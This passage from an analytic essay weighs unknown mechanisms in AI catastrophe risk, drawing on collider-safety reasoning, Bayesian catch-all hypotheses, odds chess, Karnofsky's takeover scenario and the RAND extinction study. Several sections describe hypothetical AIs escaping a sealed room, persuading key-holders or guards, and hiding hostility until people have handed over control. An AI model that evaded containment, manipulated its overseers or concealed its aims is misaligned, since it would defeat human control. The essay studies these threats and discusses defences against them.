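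Ord and colleagues think anyone who wants to use a low probability must justify it. In their example, society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and a catastrophe follows would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only 1 safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They had seen no argument for a figure that low. They ask for reasons, so it isn't enough to reply that a person who had never read a safety report would already give a far lower chance of a collider destroying the Earth, because that is also an intuition.

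They also answer some other objections. If no argument is ever certain, the formula might seem to prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody has a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Their own argument might also be flawed, but they calculate that even someone who is 90 per cent sure it is flawed should still raise a reported risk of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷. Nobody can remove the possibility of error, but a second, independent argument reduces it, which is why the sequence of arguments about black holes is worth more than a longer calculation would be.

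### What carries over to AI

Applying the formula to a superintelligence requires a value for P(*X* | *A*), and nobody has a calculation comparable to the ones for colliders. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is only a difference of degree, since risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgments. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper adds that the usual complaint about letting tiny probabilities dictate decisions doesn't apply, because the risks people claim for AI are far from tiny. That is a fair reason to act without exact numbers, but judgments about AI risk still lack the kind of support that white dwarfs gave the physicists.

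Unlike particle collisions, which have occurred in nature for billions of years, superintelligence has no natural precedent. The closest natural example is probably humans, who outcompeted other animals by being more intelligent. That example isn't reassuring, and it doesn't tell us much about a machine that would be dealing with people rather than other animals.

If physicists have overlooked a danger, a collider will cause a disaster only if it happens to trigger that danger, whereas an AI trying to escape from a sealed computer would be looking for whatever its designers had missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the argument that the seal is secure. If only an accident could expose the flaw, and the chance of that were also 1 in 1,000, the added risk would be one in a million. If the AI had an even chance of finding and using the flaw, the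 added risk would be 1 in 2,000.

Extra barriers help less against an AI that searches for flaws than against accidents. Suppose there are three barriers, each with a 50 per cent chance of having a flaw. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting any existing flaw, its chance of getting through all three is about one in eight billion. An AI that found every flaw would have a one in eight chance. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess a risk as objectively as possible while a second tries to show that the danger is real, and having each team criticize the other's work. This is even more useful against an opponent that searches for flaws, but a team less capable than the AI could miss flaws that the AI finds.

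Some physical claims don't depend on who runs the experiment, because the evidence for them concerns how particles interact, which a more intelligent experimenter can't change. The evidence from white dwarfs applies equally to a collider built by an AI and one built by CERN, up to the energies that cosmic rays reach often enough. The calculation about nitrogen would still hold if an AI designed the bomb, and Carroll's argument about undiscovered forces in ordinary matter applies no matter who handles the matter.

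Natural evidence about self-copying machines is less useful. Bacteria have been competing for more than three billion years, and none has turned the whole surface of the Earth into copies of itself. This suggests that a cell able to do so is hard to produce through small changes to existing ones. But an engineer could start from a design that evolution would never reach. Some bacteria also transformed the planet more than two billion years ago by adding oxygen to the air, which probably killed many of the organisms that lived without it.

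Natural events provide no evidence about arrangements that only technology can produce, such as a computer chip with a hidden radio in its wiring or a picture designed for one person's brain. Engineers can still look for limits that apply to every mechanism. For example, a computer that draws a kilowatt can't give off more than a kilowatt for long, whatever mechanism it uses. That limit is certain but not much help, because a mobile phone can reach a mast several kilometres away with about a watt. If engineers put the computer in a sealed metal room, they could measure how much radio power escaped at each frequency, and so limit what it could achieve by radio. The computer might still persuade someone with a key to open the room.

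## How much weight an unspecified possibility deserves

Even if engineers sealed the room completely and gave the key to someone nobody could persuade, a critic could still say that the AI might get out in a way nobody has thought of. Philosophers of science call this kind of claim a catch-all hypothesis. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* defines it as the hypothesis that all the available theories are false, and takes the term from a 1970 work by the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony.

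The catch-all hypothesis, that the explanation is something not on the list, is sometimes true. In 1900 astronomers had several explanations for the extra drift in Mercury's orbit, including an unseen planet, dust near the Sun and a tiny change to Newton's formula. All were wrong, and the right answer was general relativity, which nobody had thought of yet.

The difficulty is that a catch-all makes no definite prediction. If *C* is the catch-all, *D* is the data and *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on are the theories people have thought of, Bayes' rule gives

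P(*C* | *D*) = P(*D* | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(*D* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*D* | *H*₁) P(*H*₁) + P(*D* | *H*₂) P(*H*₂) + …]

To use this, the astronomers would have needed P(*D* | *C*), the chance that "something else" would make Mercury drift by the amount they saw. But "something else" included theories with no drift and theories with a thousand times as much, so they could have defended almost any number. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists compare named theories only with each other, because the catch-all term then cancels out. That helps in choosing between Newton and Einstein, but not in deciding how much to worry about the catch-all itself.

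### How much a failed search should reassure people

Suppose specialists spend a year looking for a way out of the sealed room and find none. If a weakness has a prior probability *p*, and the search had a chance *f* of finding it if it existed, its probability after the search is

*p*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *pf*)

A search might have a 99 per cent chance of finding a named weakness, such as a radio leak, but only a 10 per cent chance of finding one that nobody has thought of.

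| Probability before the search | Afterwards, for a radio leak | Afterwards, for an unknown weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 0.9 in a million |

After the search, people who began with very different opinions about the radio leak would all consider it unlikely. But their opinions about the unknown weakness would hardly change, and the estimates of the most and least worried people would still differ by a factor of about half a million. Even the 10 per cent is a guess, because nobody can say how good a search is at finding a weakness that hasn't been described.

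Records of past surprises can sometimes give a better estimate than a guess. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If *n*₁ kinds have appeared exactly once in *N* observations, that chance is about *n*₁/*N*. For example, if a company has recorded 200 break-ins, and 10 methods were each used only once, the chance that the next burglar will use a new method is about 5 per cent. But this assumes that the next burglar resembles the earlier ones, so the estimate would probably be too low for a superintelligence, by an amount nobody knows.

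The method at least justifies different priors for different fields. Security researchers keep finding new kinds of flaw in computers, while nobody has found an exception to the conservation of energy, so giving both the same chance of a surprise would ignore evidence.

### The charge that nobody can test such claims

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares more broadly. They ask for testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, rather than evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". The three founded Mechanize to automate work with AI, and they write that their critics tell them this will destroy the world.

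They mainly criticize the claim that AIs will have alien motives, comparing it to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with a plot, but without specific evidence the plot is implausible. The same objection applies at least as well to unknown mechanisms, because if today's AIs find none, a believer can always say that those AIs weren't clever enough.

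Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe with a figure that the merchant John Graunt published in 1662. Using London's death records, Graunt calculated that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before the age of six. The records did not give ages, so he inferred them from causes of death such as teething and worms, but readers could check both his reasoning and his arithmetic. They cannot do the same for a probability based on mechanisms that nobody has described.

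Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that any path to disaster that people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence. So nobody can give a detailed example of something only a superintelligence could think of. But Nielsen accepts that this would be true whether the fears were well founded or "total baloney", so the lack of an example isn't evidence for either side.

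Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can often predict where something will end up without predicting how it will get there. This is true of some things. Nobody can predict when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Physicists know this because they have measured the decay of huge numbers of similar atoms. A good theory of an outcome also usually predicts something along the way. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth next year can predict where telescopes will see it next week.

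Optimists can have the same problem. If an optimist and a pessimist agree about everything AI will do until 2035 and disagree only about what happens then, no earlier observation can favour either of them.

Bayes' rule also limits how far anyone can protect a belief from evidence. Before you see the result of a test, your confidence in a hypothesis *H* must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result:

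P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*)

Here *E* is one result and "not *E*" is the other. If reading about Krenn's strange detectors made someone more confident in unknown mechanisms, they should have become less confident had the program produced only familiar designs.

Researchers could therefore extend the prediction test for strange pictures to devices that AIs have designed. If specialists wrongly rejected a growing share of the designs as AIs improved, that would support the claim that a superintelligence would find mechanisms nobody expects. If their error rate stayed flat over many years of improvement, the claim would lose support.

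The test would give useful warning only if AI improves gradually, as Barnett and colleagues expect. They point out that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, yet it can't take over the world, and they think AIs will spend time at a similar level of power. Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be no chance to learn from mistakes once an AI is powerful enough to win.

### Is the world enough like chess?

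Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example of a predictable outcome is the chess program Stockfish beating any human. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they explain that the rules of chess determine the result of every possible sequence of moves, but no player can work out all the consequences. A stronger player knows more of them. Chess is therefore a reasonable model of undiscovered effects of known laws, but a poor model of new fundamental physics, because no chess program wins by discovering a new rule.

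People can predict that Stockfish will win because they have a record of results. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. On average, a player rated *D* points above an opponent should score

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish at 3,700 and the highest rating any human has reached at 2,882. With a gap that large, the human should score less than one point in a hundred games. Nobody has a rating for controlling the world, or a set of past games between humanity and superintelligences from which to calculate one.

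The same essay points out that people understand some chess positions better than Stockfish does and still lose to it. So an AI would not have to be better than people at everything to win a conflict with them. But chess has only two players, and one can win only if the other loses. People and AIs might not be opponents, AIs might not all be on the same side, and people can change the rules, for example by switching off a data centre.

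Even a much stronger chess player can't win from every position. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes "odds" games, in which the stronger player starts with a piece missing. As a child, titotal enjoyed playing a much better opponent who started without a queen.

Modern chess programs play surprisingly well without a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against a version of the program Leela that starts without its queen. This result is for blitz chess, where each player has only a few minutes. One rough calculation, which valued a pawn at 200 Elo points, had put a program rated 3,500 at the level of a 1,500-rated amateur when playing without its queen.

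People do much better with more time. In the Jerusalem tournament, players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and Leela started most games without a rook:

| Leela's opponents, with a rook missing from Leela's side | Their average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Rating implied by Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading grandmasters, mostly with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 2,714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2,909 |
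| Tournament players with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2,321 |

Leela's rating was about 600 points lower in the longer games than in the shorter ones, although it moved quickly in both. The people who beat it mostly did so by simplifying the position until their extra rook decided the game. This was hard, and every winner played at least 97 per cent accurately by the website's measure.

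Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a blitz contest in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponents gave up only a knight. Several grandmasters failed to break even. Jeffery Xiong, who is rated above 2,700 in blitz, had a losing first day but won the match by 20 points to 14. An extra second per move helped people considerably.

The outcome of a conflict with an AI would likewise depend on what each side started with and how much time people had. People now control nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations, which is a much larger advantage than a rook. They could lose it gradually by putting AIs in charge of these things. An AI could wait for that to happen before it did anything hostile, and people, unlike chess players, might not know until then that a conflict had begun.

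In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI could win by planning many moves ahead. They argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan extends, because the future is unpredictable, and that people could compete by using AI tools that have only short-term goals. If they are right, the chess example exaggerates the value of brilliant strategy, though an AI might still win with ordinary strategies and better short-term skills.

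### When the stakes replace the evidence

People sometimes argue that even a tiny chance of an unknown mechanism deserves enormous attention because it could kill everyone. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger threatens to kill 10³⁰ people by magic unless you give him £5. Even if you think there is only one chance in 10²⁰ that he can do it, the expected number of deaths is ten billion, more than the number of people alive, so it seems you should pay. If you think the chance is smaller, he can threaten more people.

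One reply to the mugger is to treat very small chances as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed doing this for any chance below 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores a similar chance of dying that day. But a hundred separate risks of 1 in 20,000 add up to about half a per cent, and Buffon's rule would ignore them all. Robin Hanson suggested instead that the chance of one person's choice deciding the fate of *N* people should fall roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, so the mugger would gain nothing by threatening more people. Ord and colleagues' answer about the dropped pencil also applies here, since paying the mugger might cause the disaster just as easily as refusing.

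Most people who fear superintelligence don't rely on tiny probabilities, but their reasons for expecting a disaster may not apply to every way it could happen. If someone shows a 10 per cent risk from AIs using ordinary weapons, for example, that does not make new fundamental physics any more likely.

Unknown mechanisms could also help defenders. In the 1970s, mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages over a line that others are tapping. Few specialists had thought this was possible. Nielsen cites it as an example of a new phenomenon hidden in existing ideas. The discovery made eavesdropping harder, and an AI might make others like it.

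However, the benefits and dangers might not cancel out. A hostile AI could choose when to attack, and defenders can't use a mechanism they haven't found. A new way to protect messages wouldn't help against a new disease. But defenders could use AIs to look for weaknesses first, if those AIs were really on their side.

### Whether catastrophe needs unknown mechanisms

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs could defeat humanity without exploiting unknown mechanisms. He assumes that AIs are only about as capable as skilled people, and that for some reason they work together against humanity. Training such an AI would take far more computing power than running one copy. If training took 10³⁰ operations and one copy used 10¹⁴ operations per second, for example, the computing power used for training could run about 300 million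 copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, which he says is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces.

His AIs would use familiar methods. They would earn money, find flaws in software, rent servers through human allies, and bribe or threaten people they needed. They would also develop weapons, which might require discoveries, but people have made new weapons throughout history. He thinks that having many AIs in different companies would not protect people if all those AIs cooperated against them.

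Karnofsky deliberately assumes that the AIs are hostile and cooperate with each other instead of arguing for it, so his post doesn't show that a takeover is likely. He also says little about how quickly people would notice one. But under that assumption, hundreds of millions of skilled AI workers would be dangerous even if they never discovered any unknown mechanisms.

A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, took a narrower approach. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he is more worried about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat of extinction. They then looked for one using three named dangers:

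- **Nuclear war.** The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered pandemics.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000. The team thought extinction was plausible, but an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would not kill everyone. The team thought that deliberately releasing a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases might, if an AI could hide production on that scale.

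ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarizes the result as possible but extremely difficult. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary equipment, get people to help it without being noticed, and keep itself running after humans were gone. Because the team worked from named mechanisms, other specialists can check and correct its claims, but the study can't be used to assess mechanisms nobody has named. It also considers only extinction, so a disaster that killed half of humanity would not count.

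Nielsen considers the unnamed mechanisms in terms of what he calls "recipes for ruin". He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could destroy the world by following a simple recipe. The answer depends on physics and existing technology, so people can consider the question without deciding what an AI could do. A second question is whether a superintelligence could discover such a recipe. Nielsen is unsure of both answers but very worried about both.

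One of Nielsen's examples is ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It is solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more ice-nine, so a single crystal eventually freezes the oceans. People often object that if ice-nine were possible, it would already have formed by chance. Nielsen replies that a crystal would not have to be very complicated to have never formed that way.

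A rough calculation supports him. The oceans contain about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If each has moved into a new arrangement a trillion times a second for four billion years, there have been about 10⁷⁶ arrangements. If every molecule in a seed crystal had to find the right one of ten positions by chance, a seed of 80 molecules would probably never have formed. Real molecules attract each other into place, so a seed would have to be larger than this to be as unlikely, but the age of the oceans still can't rule out every possible seed.

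Something similar happened on a small scale in 1998, when the HIV drug ritonavir began to crystallize in a new form that dissolved poorly. Tiny seeds of this form spread through the manufacturer's facilities and made further batches crystallize the same way. The company had to withdraw the capsules until it found another formulation. Chemists already knew that drugs could have several crystal forms, but nobody had predicted this one. The case shows that undiscovered forms of ordinary matter can spread, but the damage was limited to one product, so it does not show that a recipe for ruin exists.

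Unknown mechanisms matter less to the total risk when known ones are already dangerous. If known mechanisms have a probability *k* of causing a catastrophe and unknown ones independently have a probability *u*, the total is

1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *u*)

With *k* at 10 per cent and *u* at 1 per cent, the total is 10.9 per cent, and ignoring unknown mechanisms would barely change what people should do. If safeguards reduced *k* to 0.01 per cent, the total would be about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from unknown mechanisms. The argument that AI is dangerous therefore doesn't need them, but anyone who claims that a particular AI can't escape has to consider them.

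Judging by the public accounts available in early October 2026, no AI incident disclosed that year involved a mechanism that was new to specialists.

### Five questions for three claims

Because evidence hardly affects a catch-all, it is more useful to replace it with a definite claim and ask five questions about that. They give quite different answers for three mechanisms that people often mention together:

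| Question | Faster-than-light signalling | Rapid molecular manufacturing | Words that compel almost anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which law applies? | Relativity forbids it | No known law forbids it | No known law forbids it |
| In what regime? | Everywhere that physicists have tested relativity | Ordinary matter, where the laws are known but exact calculations are impractical | Human brains, which nobody can model accurately |
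| What data would an AI need? | A repeatable violation of relativity | Experiments on building stiff structures molecule by molecule | Responses from many people, or long observation of one |
| How long would it take? | Nobody can say, because there is no known way to start | Probably years of laboratory work | Seconds to test a message, but perhaps months to influence someone deeply |
| Is there an existence proof? | No | Only a partial one, because cells build themselves from soft materials | Only for some people in some situations |

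Faster-than-light signalling deserves the least weight. In 2011 physicists reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN to Italy had arrived 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. If neutrinos were always faster than light by the same proportion, those from a star that astronomers saw explode in 1987 should have arrived about four years before its light. They arrived only a few hours before it, because the light took longer to get out of the star. In 2012 the team traced most of the error to a badly connected cable. Entangled particles don't provide a way to signal either, because the results of measuring one look random whatever someone does to the other. Anyone planning for AI risk can ignore this possibility until somebody replicates a measurement that contradicts relativity.

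Molecular manufacturing deserves more attention, but "rapid" is the least supported part of the claim. Even if physics permits the factories, nobody has shown that the necessary experiments could be done in only weeks. The next of Rintamaki's five steps is to build a three-dimensional structure mechanically. Planners should watch for it, because it would be a good reason to expect the remaining steps sooner.

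Whether some words could compel almost anyone is harder to judge, because no theory of the mind is as reliable as relativity. In an experiment in the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and typed messages to persuade volunteers to release him, though they had said that nothing could make them do it. He won three of five games. The conversations are secret, the volunteers were not a typical group, and nobody was guarding a real AI. The games show that some confident people give in, as research on persuasion also suggests, but not that almost everyone would.

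Whether a message would work on some people or almost everyone affects how people should guard an AI. Suppose three guards must all agree to open the door, and they never discuss the message. If it works on 30 per cent of people, it will succeed less than 3 per cent of the time. If it works on 99 per cent, it will succeed 97 per cent of the time. Extra guards are a good defence against a very persuasive AI, as long as they don't share the same weakness, but they would be almost useless against a message that worked on nearly everyone.
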